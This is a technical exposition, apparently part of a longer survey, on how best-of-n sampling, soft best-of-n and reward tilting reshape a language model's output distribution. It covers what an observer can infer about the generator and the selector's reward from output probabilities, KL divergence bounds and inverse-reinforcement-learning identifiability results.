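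The gap in log-ratio between two responses depends on the generator as well as n. It is about n times the logarithm of the ratio of their quantiles, so it widens when the generator writes more responses that rank between them. Pukdee and colleagues used this to improve training data. On a dataset about harmful responses, they kept the selector's reward the same and changed how drafts were weighted before selection. Giving more weight to low-scoring drafts made the learned ranking more accurate, and giving more weight to high-scoring drafts made it substantially worse.

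### When best-of-n and tilting agree

The tilting inversion would recover the true reward gaps from a best-of-n system only if that system were also a tilted version of p by the same reward. For continuous rewards, this requires

n·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ = exp(r(y)/β)/Z

Take logarithms, and let b be the highest possible reward, where F = 1. Then

r(y) = b + β·(n−1)·log F(y)

or, solving for the quantile,

F(y) = exp[(r(y) − b)/(β·(n−1))]

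This describes an exponential distribution turned upside down. The generator's drafts cluster just below the maximum reward and become rarer further down, with an average shortfall of β·(n−1). With n = 4 and β = 1, the average draft falls 3 points short of the maximum, half fall within 2.1 points of it, and 1% fall more than 13.8 points short. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient when independent drafts never have equal rewards. (Their β multiplies the reward, so it corresponds to 1/β here.) If the drafts have this distribution, with an average shortfall of μ, best-of-n matches tilting for every n, with β = μ/(n−1). The bell curve in the table above does not meet the condition.

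Best-of-n and tilting can agree exactly even when the distribution is discrete. In the toy case, let the rewards of A, B, C and D be their best-of-4 log-ratios, −2.75, −0.34, 0.73 and 1.24. Tilting with β = 1 then gives the best-of-4 distribution by construction, and best-of-4 still gives it because the order has not changed. This contradicts Balasundaram and Rameshwar's inference that exact agreement is possible only for continuous distributions. Their theorem does not cover this case, since the generator can draw the same answer twice. They also show that the two systems can agree closely when there are many responses. If d responses are equally likely and their rewards follow the logarithmic formula above, the KL divergence between the systems is about n/(8(n−2)·d²), which is 0.000016 nats for n = 10 and d = 100.

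Another exception is a selector that only checks whether an answer is correct and picks at random among those that pass. All correct answers have one log-ratio and all incorrect answers another. Tilting with some β always reproduces these two values, but the β needed depends on the prompt. With n = 4, the log-ratios differ by 2.00 on a prompt the generator gets right 30% of the time and by 1.46 on one it gets right 5% of the time. An observer who assumed tilting with a single β would conclude that correctness earns more reward on the first prompt, although the selector applies the same check to both.

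For more general rewards, the KL divergence between best-of-n and tilting, divided by the length of the text, can also go to zero as the text gets longer. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* proves this for texts of m independent tokens whose rewards add up, when n grows as exp(mδ) for a fixed δ. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the proof to texts in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The total divergence may still grow, but more slowly than the text. The number of candidates is also impractically large, about 70 billion for δ = 0.1 and 250 tokens.

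*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) warns that, for practical values of n, best-of-n does not necessarily approximate tilting. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) also distinguish the two in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. Their method forecasts how human ratings change under tilting, and they convert n into a KL divergence before applying it to best-of-n. This conversion matches the strength of the two rules but not the spacing of their log-ratios.

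A variant called best-of-Poisson draws the number of candidates at random from a shifted Poisson distribution. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that if the generator's rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, so that each reward equals its own quantile, the log-ratio is

log(1 + μF) + μ·(F − 1)

where μ is the parameter of the Poisson distribution. The second term is a straight line in F, as it would be under tilting, and the result is numerically very close to a tilted system. But this depends on the uniform rewards. The selector still picks the highest-scoring candidate, so raising D's reward to 300 would again change nothing.

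### Soft best-of-n

To make reward values visible in the output, a selector has to use them when it chooses. The soft best-of-n rule from the first section does so, picking candidate i out of n with probability

exp(rᵢ/λ) / [exp(r₁/λ) + … + exp(rₙ/λ)]

where λ is a temperature. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) maps the connections between this rule and the others. As λ goes to zero, the choice becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows, it becomes a uniformly random pick, which returns the generator. If λ stays fixed and n grows, the system approaches reward tilting with β = λ.

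For finite n the log-ratios fall short of the tilted ones. The table compares the three rules on the toy example:

| Answer | Reward | Tilting, β = 1 | Best-of-4 | Soft best-of-4, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.55 | −2.75 | −0.93 |
| B | 1 | −0.55 | −0.34 | −0.13 |
| C | 2 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| D | 3 | 1.45 | 1.24 | 0.92 |

Under soft best-of-4 the gaps are 0.80, 0.62 and 0.43. They are more even than those of best-of-4, but they shrink towards the top because a response with a high reward also raises the denominator of its own selection probability. An observer who knows n can correct for this. The system's probabilities are the derivatives, with respect to each r/λ, of the average logarithm of that denominator. This average is strictly convex except along shifts that add the same amount to every reward, so for n of at least 2 only one set of reward differences (in units of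 λ) fits a given p and q. Very large rewards are still hard to recover in practice. Raising D's reward to 300 lifts its log-ratio from 0.92 to 1.24, but so does raising it to 30, because D cannot be selected from a batch that does not contain it.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an upper bound of log(1 + V/n) on the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the soft best-of-n distribution, where V is the variance of exp(r/λ) over the generator's drafts, divided by the square of its mean. When n is large, the bound falls in proportion to 1/n. In the toy case V is 1.44, so the bound for n = 4 is 0.31 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.09. The paper also claims that the 1/n rate is the best possible, but a direct calculation does not support its two-outcome example. With equally likely outcomes, exp(1/λ) = 3 and n = 10, the paper's formula gives 0.025 nats and the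 true value is about 0.001, so the convergence may well be faster than 1/n.

Strong selection makes the bound much looser. For rewards between 0 and 1, V is at most sinh²(1/(2λ)), which is 0.27 at λ = 1 and about 5,500 at λ = 0.1. To guarantee a divergence below 0.01 nats, a selector would need 27 candidates at λ = 1 and about 550,000 at λ = 0.1.

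## Theory: the KL bound and how much evidence each best-of-n output carries

An observer who knows p and q can measure how strongly a best-of-n system selects, even without seeing its reward values. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio over the system's outputs. For long texts, it has a simple formula that depends only on n.

### The average log-ratio

If every possible response is very improbable, the reward quantiles of the n drafts behave like n independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. The system returns the draft with the largest quantile. The largest quantile is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ, so it follows the Beta(n,1) distribution, with density n·uⁿ⁻¹ and mean n/(n+1). On average, the best of 4 drafts outranks 80% of what the generator writes, and the best of 64 outranks 98.5%.

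The log-ratio is log n + (n−1)·log F, as in the previous section. To average it, note that −log F exceeds t exactly when F is below e⁻ᵗ, which for the winner has probability e⁻ⁿᵗ. So −log F follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, and

KL(q‖p) = log n − (n−1)/n

| n | Largest possible log-ratio, log n | Average log-ratio (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
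| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 |

For large n the KL is about log n − 1, so doubling the number of drafts adds only about 0.69 nats.

Beirami and colleagues describe a selector called rewind-and-repeat, which keeps redrawing until a draft lands in the top 1/n of the generator's distribution. It averages n drafts, the number best-of-n always uses, but it multiplies the probability of every acceptable response by n, so its KL is exactly log n. Best-of-n has a lower KL because its winner falls outside the top 1/n about 37% of the time for large n.

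### From an equality to an upper bound

For several years researchers used the formula as an equality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, lists KL values for its best-of-n systems taken directly from the formula, such as 1.2 nats at n = 8 and 5.2 at n = 512. The project's final reinforcement learning models had KLs of 18 nats (1.3 billion parameters) and 14 nats (6.7 billion). By the formula, best-of-n would need about 180 million drafts per prompt to reach 18 nats.

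In 2022, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* presented the formula as exact. It put the n needed for 10 nats at around 60,000. In OpenAI's experiments, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, also computed the KL of best-of-n from n alone.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. They say OpenAI's derivation of the equality implicitly assumes that the distribution has no point masses, meaning single outcomes with positive probability, although OpenAI does mention this condition. Every text a language model can write has positive probability, so the equality is never exact for a language model, but the error may be negligible or very large.

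Their simplest example has two outcomes, 0 and 1, which the generator produces equally often, and a selector that prefers 1. The system returns 0 only if all n drafts are 0, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The KL is then

KL(q‖p) = log 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ)

where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. This gives 0.13 nats at n = 2 and 0.46 at n = 4. It never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, because selection cannot more than double a probability of one half. At n = 64 the formula gives 3.17.

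The proof bounds each response's contribution to the KL separately. A response with probability p(y) occupies the interval of quantiles from F⁻ to F. If rewards were continuous, the ratio at quantile u would be n·uⁿ⁻¹, which varies across the interval. The response's actual ratio r is the average of n·uⁿ⁻¹ over the interval. The KL sums r·log r, a convex function of the ratio, and averaging before applying a convex function cannot raise the result. Each response therefore contributes at most as much as its interval would in the continuous case.

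Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the bound in another way. Any reward distribution can be simulated by applying a non-decreasing function to an exponential random number, so the best of n rewards comes from the largest of n exponential numbers. The KL divergence between that largest number and a single exponential number is exactly log n − (n−1)/n, and applying the function to both cannot increase it. This argument also covers infinitely many responses and tied rewards, which Beirami and colleagues' assumptions exclude. For ties, it requires that responses sharing a reward appear in the same proportions in the system as in the generator, which holds if the selector breaks ties at random.

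### How large the error is

If no response has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula exceeds the true KL by at most

2n(n−1)δ

For n = 64 and δ of one in a billion, this error bound is about 0.000008 nats, so the formula is safe for almost any long text. The bound is quite loose for shorter outputs. With 100 equally likely responses and n = 10, it allows an error of 1.8 nats, more than the formula's value of 1.40, while the actual error is about 0.0004. Even in the four-answer example, the formula is fairly close at n = 4, giving 0.636 nats when the true KL is 0.587.

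The error becomes large when n is high enough for the selector to find the best response repeatedly. If the generator writes the top-ranked response with probability ε, no ratio can exceed 1/ε, so the KL cannot exceed log(1/ε). In the four-answer example, this limit is 2.30 nats. The KL for best-of-64 is 2.29 nats, but the formula gives 3.17.

The KL may also rise in steps. Beirami and colleagues constructed a case with 200 responses in which the best, second-best and third-best had probabilities of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, respectively. The KL levelled off once the samples reliably included the third-best response, then rose again near n = 1,000 as the second-best began to appear and near n = 100,000 as the best did. They also tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on four prompts, using the response's likelihood or brevity as the reward. On prompts with a narrow range of answers, such as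 "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at n of about 20. They chose the prompts to illustrate the effect, so the test does not show how common such prompts are.

To estimate the KL in these cases, they propose a formula that uses the generator's probability of the returned response, ε:

d(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] · log([1 − (1−ε)ⁿ]/ε)

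This treats the returned response as if it were the top-ranked one. The first term uses the continuous formula for everything below that response, and the last term uses the response's exact log-ratio. The estimate is the average of d(ε) over several outputs. Some outsiders could calculate it, because it requires n and probabilities from the generator but not the reward.

In the two-outcome example with n = 4, the true KL is 0.46 nats, the estimate is 0.50 and the formula gives 0.64. The estimate improves less on the formula in the four-answer example, where it averages 0.622 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimate never exceeds the formula. They also conjecture that its average never falls below the true KL. This has no proof, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

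Researchers often compare methods by plotting reward against KL. Earlier plots that used the formula put best-of-n's KL too high, so the correction makes best-of-n look better than it did in those comparisons.

### Evidence per output

Suppose an observer knows both distributions exactly and wants to tell whether a product is the bare generator or a best-of-n system. Each output multiplies the odds in favour of best-of-n by q/p, so it contributes log(q/p) nats of evidence. If the product is a best-of-n system, the average contribution is the KL. Going from even odds to 20 to 1 takes log 20, or 3.00 nats. For n = 2, each output contributes 0.19 nats on average, so this takes about 16 outputs. For n = 64, a single output is typically enough.

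The likelihood ratio gathers evidence at least as fast, on average, as any other way of scoring the outputs. *E-valuator* (2025) uses a version of this result to monitor AI agents. Its version concerns e-variables, which are non-negative scores that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Among all e-variables, the likelihood ratio has the highest expected logarithm under the alternative. If the outputs come from the bare generator, the ratio averages 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the observer checks after every output and stops as soon as it does.

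Mroueh extends the KL bound to other measures of the distance between p and q, and two of them bear on this test. The total variation distance determines how often the observer would be right after seeing one output, if both hypotheses were equally likely beforehand. The reversed divergence, KL(p‖q), is the average evidence against best-of-n when the product is really the bare generator. For long texts the bounds are essentially exact and give the following:

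| n | Outputs needed for 20 to 1, on average evidence | Correct guesses from one output | KL(p‖q), nats per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 62.5% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 5 | 74% | 1.61 |
| 16 | 2 | 89% | 12.2 |
| 64 | 1 | 96% | 58.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.6% | 992 |

The last column grows roughly in proportion to n, while the KL in the other direction grows only with log n. This is because the generator sometimes writes the good drafts that a best-of-64 system returns, but mostly writes drafts that such a system would almost never return. A draft of median quality has a log-ratio of −39.5 at n = 64. If a provider claimed to use best-of-64 but served unselected drafts, one reply would usually expose this.

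When n is 2, an observer with 16 outputs reaches odds of 20 to 1 only a little more than half the time, and needs about 46 outputs for a 95% chance. When n is 64, a single output is enough 69% of the time. A single output is never enough when n is below 20, because no likelihood ratio exceeds n. In the two-outcome example, each output gives at most 0.69 nats however large n is, so the observer needs at least five.

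These figures apply only if the observer already knows how the selector ranks responses, because q depends on that ranking. An observer who must also learn the ranking from the outputs will need many more of them.

### What the log-ratios reveal about the selector

For long texts, the log-ratio of a best-of-n output is log n minus an exponential random variable with mean (n−1)/n, whatever the reward. A selector that prefers short replies and one that prefers long replies return very different texts, but at the same n the log-ratios of their outputs have the same distribution. The observer can therefore infer from the KL how many drafts the selector chose from, but not what it prefers. To learn the preference, the observer must look at which texts have high log-ratios.

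Under reward tilting, by contrast, the distribution of log-ratios has the same shape as the reward distribution. If the generator's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the log-ratios of the tilted system's outputs are also normally distributed, with standard deviation σ/β and mean σ²/(2β²).

If the observer knows the system is best-of-n, the largest log-ratio gives a much better estimate of n than the average does. With 100 outputs from a best-of-64 system, the average places n between about 53 and 78 with 95% confidence. The largest log-ratio typically falls about 0.01 short of log n, which would put n at about 63. This estimate requires exact log-ratios, because any error in them carries over directly to the maximum.

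In Mroueh's results, the log n ceiling is the limit of the Rényi divergences, which give more weight to the largest ratios as their order increases. A log-ratio above this ceiling rules out best-of-n with that n.

This test can also distinguish best-of-n from tilting when their KLs are equal. If rewards are normally distributed, a tilted system with the same KL as best-of-16 exceeds the ceiling of 2.77 on about 31% of its outputs, so a few dozen outputs would almost certainly include one that rules out best-of-16.

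When there are only a few likely responses, the KL does depend slightly on the selector's preferences. Reversing the ranking in the four-answer example, so that A is best and D worst, lowers the KL at n = 4 from 0.587 to 0.540 nats. An observer who knew n could in principle use the KL alone to tell these two rankings apart. The difference comes from how common the top-ranked answers are, but rankings that give similar KLs would still be hard to distinguish.

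The KL also limits how much reward the selector can gain. Mroueh proves that if the generator's rewards have tails no heavier than a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average reward rises by at most σ·√(2·KL), whatever the selection method. When the rewards follow a bell curve, tilting reaches this limit exactly, and best-of-4 comes close, with a gain of 1.03σ compared with a limit of 1.13σ. An observer who measures the KL can therefore bound the gain in standard deviations without knowing what the selector rewards or how large a standard deviation is in the selector's units.

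## Theory: system outputs alone do not determine the reward

The calculations so far require both p and q. Users of a closed chatbot see only its replies, so at best they can learn q. Even if they know q exactly, along with the selection rule and its strength, almost any reward remains possible.

### Under tilting, any reward fits

Suppose the observer knows that a system tilts its generator with strength β but doesn't know what the generator is. Take any distribution p′ that gives every response some probability, and define

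r′(x,y) = β·log[q(y|x)/p′(y|x)]

Tilting p′ by r′ gives back q, by the same identity that gives a reward for any pair of distributions. The observer can also start from any reward r′, because tilting a generator proportional to q·exp(−r′/β) by r′ also gives q.

Each row of this table accounts exactly for the outputs of the tilted four-answer system with β = 1:

| Assumed generator (A, B, C, D) | Rewards that then fit (A = 0) |
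|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 (the true one) | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 0.25 each | 0, 0.71, 1.31, 1.61 |
| 0.085, 0.173, 0.314, 0.427 (the outputs themselves) | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.007, 0.041, 0.203, 0.749 | 0, −1, −2, −3 |

In the last row, the selector penalises exactly what the true selector rewards. Its generator writes D far too often, and the selector reduces D's frequency to match the other systems. More data cannot distinguish the four systems, because they all send users the same replies with the same frequencies. More prompts don't help either, because the construction works separately for each prompt.

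### Under best-of-n, any ranking fits

Even when the observer knows the generator, a best-of-n system's outputs determine only the ranking of responses by reward, and without the generator they don't determine even that. Suppose the observer knows n and the system's output probabilities q, and picks an arbitrary ranking of the responses from worst to best. Under best-of-n, the total system probability of a response and everything below it equals Fⁿ, where F is the reward quantile, the generator's total probability for those same responses. The observer can therefore add up q in the chosen order, take the n-th root of each running total to get F, and subtract neighbouring values to get the generator's probabilities. The running totals never decrease and end at 1, so the result is always a valid distribution, and any ranking is consistent with the outputs.

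For the best-of-4 system, whose true ranking puts D first and A last, the reverse ranking gives:

| Answer, worst to best | System probability | Running total | Fourth root | Generator probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.766 | 0.766 |
| C | 0.416 | 0.760 | 0.934 | 0.168 |
| B | 0.215 | 0.974 | 0.994 | 0.060 |
| A | 0.026 | 1 | 1 | 0.006 |

This generator writes D in 77% of its drafts, and its selector ranks D lowest. The system returns D only when all four drafts are D, which happens 34% of the time, as in the real system. Each of the other 22 possible rankings also has a generator that fits the outputs equally well. An observer who doesn't know n can explain the outputs in even more ways, because the construction works for every n, including n = 1, where the generator is q and there is no selector.

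### Treating the generator as uniform

How often a system returns an output depends on the generator as well as the reward. In the best-of-4 example, D has a higher reward than C, but the system returns it less often. This is only because the generator produces D half as often as C. Ranking rewards by how often the system returns each output treats the generator as uniform, and so wrongly places C above D.

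Under tilting, the shortcut ranks two responses in the wrong order whenever the generator's log-probability preference for the worse one exceeds the reward gap divided by β. In the toy case, the generator favours C, the worse response, over D by log 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 1 the scaled gap is 1 nat, so the shortcut gets the order right. At β = 2 the scaled gap is 0.5 nats, so the system returns C more often than D and the shortcut gets the order wrong.

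This problem is much worse for long texts. At the branching factor of 1.23 that Yang, Li and Holtzman measured on science questions, each token lowers a reply's log-probability by about 0.21 nats on average, so an extra 100 tokens lower it by about 21 nats. Best-of-64 can raise it by at most log 64, or 4.16 nats, so ranking such replies by their probability under the system would mostly rank them by length.

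If the observer knows n, they can sometimes rule out a uniform generator. For example, best-of-4 applied to four equally likely answers would give probabilities of 0.004, 0.059, 0.254 and 0.684 in some order, and the observed system's probabilities don't match these. Under tilting, no observation of q can rule out a uniform generator.

### What the outputs still reveal

Selection can only return what the generator wrote. Under best-of-n, the ratio q/p never exceeds n, so

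p(y|x) ≥ q(y|x)/n

If a best-of-64 system gives a certain reply half the time, its generator must write that reply in an average of at least one draft in 128. This bound helps someone assess what the generator can do without the selector, such as whether it can write dangerous instructions. Even for a long text, the generator's log-probability is at most log n nats below that of the best-of-n system. For example, a reply with a log-probability of −100 under a best-of-64 system has one of at least −104.2 under the generator.

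If the generator writes y with probability p, all n drafts are y with probability pⁿ, and the system must then output y. The system's probability q for y is therefore at least pⁿ, so p is at most the n-th root of q. In the best-of-4 example, the lower and upper limits put the generator's probability for D between 0.086 and 0.766, and the true value is 0.1. The upper limit is nearly useless for long texts. At n = 64, even a text with a system probability of 10⁻³⁰ could have a generator probability of up to 0.34.

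The lower bounds over all responses add up to 1/n, since q adds up to 1. With n = 64, they account for less than 2% of the generator's probability. Tilting has no comparable bound unless the observer knows how widely the rewards vary. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, q/p is at most exp(R/β), which is about 20 in the toy case.

### Planners and rewards

The same difficulty arises with people. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer an agent's preferences from its behavior, usually assuming that the agent acts optimally, perhaps with some random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without assuming how rational the person is.

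The model represents a person with a reward function and a planner. The planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The observer knows the policy perfectly and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. They then use an earlier theorem on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a machine does on behalf of the person observed, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the evidence. Observing the person in more environments need not help, although it can resolve other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement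 learning.

Results of this kind often disappear once the observer prefers simple explanations, and the paper's main claim is that here they don't. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. They then give three explanations that nobody would accept:

- a planner that ignores rewards, paired with a reward of zero everywhere;
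- a planner that greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that greedily takes the action with the lowest reward, paired with the negative of that reward.

A short program can build each of these from the policy. Applying any correct explanation's planner to its reward also yields the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy, and all three are close to the minimum length. Reversing the sign of any reward and making its planner treat high rewards as low adds very little length to an explanation, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

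This argument depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest code, but Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations have short programs. They also only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this by arguing that the sensible explanation must specify the size of every bias, that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has yet found a simple method. The sign reversal is damaging enough without this conjecture.

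### How far the analogy goes

For an AI system, the policy corresponds to q and the person's reward to the selector's reward. The planner corresponds to the generator and the selection rule together, because these determine which q results from a given reward. The tilting table contains close analogues of the degenerate explanations. If the generator already equals q, no reward is needed to explain q. If the generator is uniform, the reward merely restates how often the system returns each response. The last row reverses the sign of the reward.

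The argument about simplicity also applies here. Tilting the generator by twice the true reward and changing the reward's sign turns the first row into the last. These changes are short to describe, so the reversed explanation is hardly longer than the true one. The shortest explanation may well be that there is no selector.

But the planners in the theorem can be any function, including one that favours low rewards, whereas tilting and best-of-n always favour high ones. Because of this restriction, the q/n bound holds and an observer who knows p can recover the reward, up to the limits set out in earlier sections. Knowing the planner isn't always enough to recover the reward, since a planner that ignores rewards is compatible with every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also work mainly with deterministic policies, while here an observer can compare the probabilities in q.

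The larger difference is that the generator is usually a separate piece of software. What counts as a bias in a person is partly a matter of judgement, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add "normative assumptions" that no observation could supply. By contrast, the provider knows which model wrote the drafts. An outsider who doesn't know needs more observations, which the next section discusses, but not necessarily a theory of rationality.

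Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point in an appendix. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and believe that her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe that his are better. She acts the same way in both cases. If she were a program, however, one version of the code would estimate her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. Reading the code could then show which motive she has, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest.

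They also respond to several fixes that others had suggested. Counting running time as well as program length does not help, because the planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as the policy itself, and the other two degenerate pairs can be made nearly as fast if planners may read the reward's source code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another elsewhere should still meet this requirement. They mention a more promising method, which starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. It relies on an assumption about the planner, which is consistent with their result.

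### A reward inside a single language model?

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict all this. It claims that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a usable reward, called the endogenous reward, which anyone with access to the model's internal scores can extract without further training.

The derivation treats writing as a series of decisions. The state s is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action a is the next token. The derivation assumes that the training text was written by an expert who maximises reward plus α times the entropy of their choices, and so prefers good text but also likes to vary it. Let Q(s,a) be the total future reward, including the entropy bonus, after choosing token a. The expert then chooses tokens with probability proportional to exp(Q/α).

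To infer Q from the text, inverse soft Q-learning looks for the function that maximises the sum over all observed tokens of

Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) = α·log Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/α)

and the sum inside V runs over all possible next tokens a′. Each term is α times the log-probability of the observed token, so maximising the sum is the same as ordinary next-token training. The logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities, are therefore a valid solution for Q, in line with the earlier result of Li, Vu and colleagues for fine-tuning. The reward of a token is its Q minus the value V of the state it leads to, which gives

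r(s,a) = α·log q(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

where q is now the language model and s′ is the next state. Added up over a whole response, the V terms cancel except for the first:

r(x,y) = α·log q(y|x) + V(x)

This is the tilting inversion without the generator's distribution p. The entropy bonus replaces p with a uniform distribution over all token sequences of a given length, because rewarding entropy is the same as penalising KL divergence from that distribution. The endogenous reward is therefore correct if, without any reward, the expert would write every such sequence equally often, including gibberish. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states the assumption differently, as the training data being near-optimal expert demonstrations.

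The fit is not evidence for the assumption. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that if the reward is the logarithm of the observed policy, the exponentiated rewards in each state add up to 1, all future values are zero, and the model returns exactly the observed policy. This works for any behaviour, however it came about. Applied to the toy generator before any selection, the method would rank A first because A is the most common answer, although A has the lowest reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) uses the same identity to conclude that pre-training builds a reward for the logical consistency of the data, but the algebra supports only a reward for being probable.

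Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same expert, so even complete knowledge of the expert's policy would not reveal the true reward. They instead bound the error in predicted preferences between two responses by αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. For 250 tokens and α = 1, the bound is below 0.1 only if ε is below 0.0008. The theorem also assumes an entropy-maximising expert, so it does not cover text that is common for reasons other than its quality.

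### What the experiments support

The endogenous reward nevertheless does well on preference benchmarks. On RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two responses, the version based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2%. The best explicit reward model in the comparison scored 70.1%, and three methods that prompt the same Qwen model to judge the responses scored between 44.2% and 64.6%. The endogenous reward was strongest on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%). On mathematics and code it scored 56.7% and 53.2%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

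The score in these tests differs from the derived reward because Li, Xu and colleagues give later tokens less weight, multiplying by 0.93 for each additional token down to a floor of 0.03. In a 250-token response, the first 49 tokens get about 70% of the total weight. This weighting reduces the penalty that a plain sum of log-probabilities imposes on long responses, but it also stops the V terms from cancelling. The derivation therefore does not justify the weighted score, and the score's accuracy supports the theory only indirectly.

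Qwen's developers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction, so some of its benchmark accuracy may come from a reward they supplied. If so, the model is a system with a selector behind it rather than a bare generator.

In a second test, the instructions in the prompt changed the reward. With a prompt describing academic preferences, the model's choices matched 76.9% of the academic choices in a dataset but 52.6% of those about entertainment. With a prompt about entertainment, the figures were 30.4% and 72.1%. The method can therefore judge by different criteria, but this is hard to reconcile with the idea that it recovers one reward that explains the training data.

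Li, Xu and colleagues also see existing judges as special cases. One asks a model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. For this judge, a uniform baseline is much more plausible, because it covers two possible replies rather than all texts. But the derivation leaves an unknown constant for every starting context, and this judge's context includes the answer being judged. The constant may therefore differ between two answers, so it may not cancel when the judge compares them.

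Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. This could be because the model contained a hidden reward for correct mathematics, or because training made its already probable outputs more probable. If a model maximises α times its original log-probability, with a KL penalty of strength β for leaving its original distribution, the optimum raises every original probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales. When α = β, this is equivalent to halving the sampling temperature, the change that produced a spurious reward in the toy example. The match isn't exact because the experiment used the weighted score, but they report a comparison only with the untrained model, which cannot separate the two explanations.

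Sharpening helps when the most probable answer is usually right, which may often be true of a model trained for mathematics. Otherwise, it makes wrong answers more likely. Sharpening the best-of-4 system's outputs without any penalty would eventually produce a system that always returns C.

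## Theory: extra observations that separate generator from selector

A closed system's outputs fit almost any reward because the observer can't tell what the generator contributed. A second set of observations may resolve this if the observer knows how it differs from the first. For example, the observer could compare the system at two selection strengths, with one response removed, with a new generator, or with the selector not running. Some of these comparisons reveal the reward under one selection rule but give no information about it under the other.

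### Two selection strengths

Suppose a provider runs two versions of a system that tilt the same generator by the same reward, with known strengths β₁ and β₂. The observer knows neither p nor r, but for each response to a prompt

log q₁(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β₁ − log Z₁

log q₂(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β₂ − log Z₂

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the generator:

log[q₂(y)/q₁(y)] = r(y)·(1/β₂ − 1/β₁) + constant

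Dividing by the bracket gives the reward up to a constant for each prompt. The observer can then divide q₁ by exp(r/β₁) and rescale to get the generator. (This is a derivation from the tilting formula, not a published theorem.) For the four-answer example with β = 1 and β = 0.5, the bracket equals 1:

| Answer | System, β = 1 | System, β = 0.5 | log(q₂/q₁) | Recovered generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
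| A | 0.085 | 0.007 | −2.44 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.173 | 0.041 | −1.44 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.314 | 0.203 | −0.44 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.427 | 0.749 | 0.56 | 0.1 |

If the observer knows only which version selects harder, they can still recover the reward up to scale, but not the generator, because the weaker version might be the bare generator.

Testing whether the system uses tilting requires at least three versions, because any two distributions fit the equation. If the system does use tilting, the third version's log-ratio to the first must be a fixed multiple of the second version's log-ratio to the first, plus a constant.

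The method fails if anything besides the strength changes between versions. A change in sampling temperature is easy to overlook. If the provider lowers the temperature of the finished β = 1 system to 0.5, the log-ratio is log q₁ plus a constant, and the observer infers the same wrong rewards as someone who treats the generator as uniform. Separately trained versions are also risky, because one run may have come closer to its optimum than the other.

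For best-of-n, the corresponding comparison is between n and a larger number m. For long texts, the formula for the log-ratio gives

q_m(y)/q_n(y) = (m/n)·F(y)ᵐ⁻ⁿ

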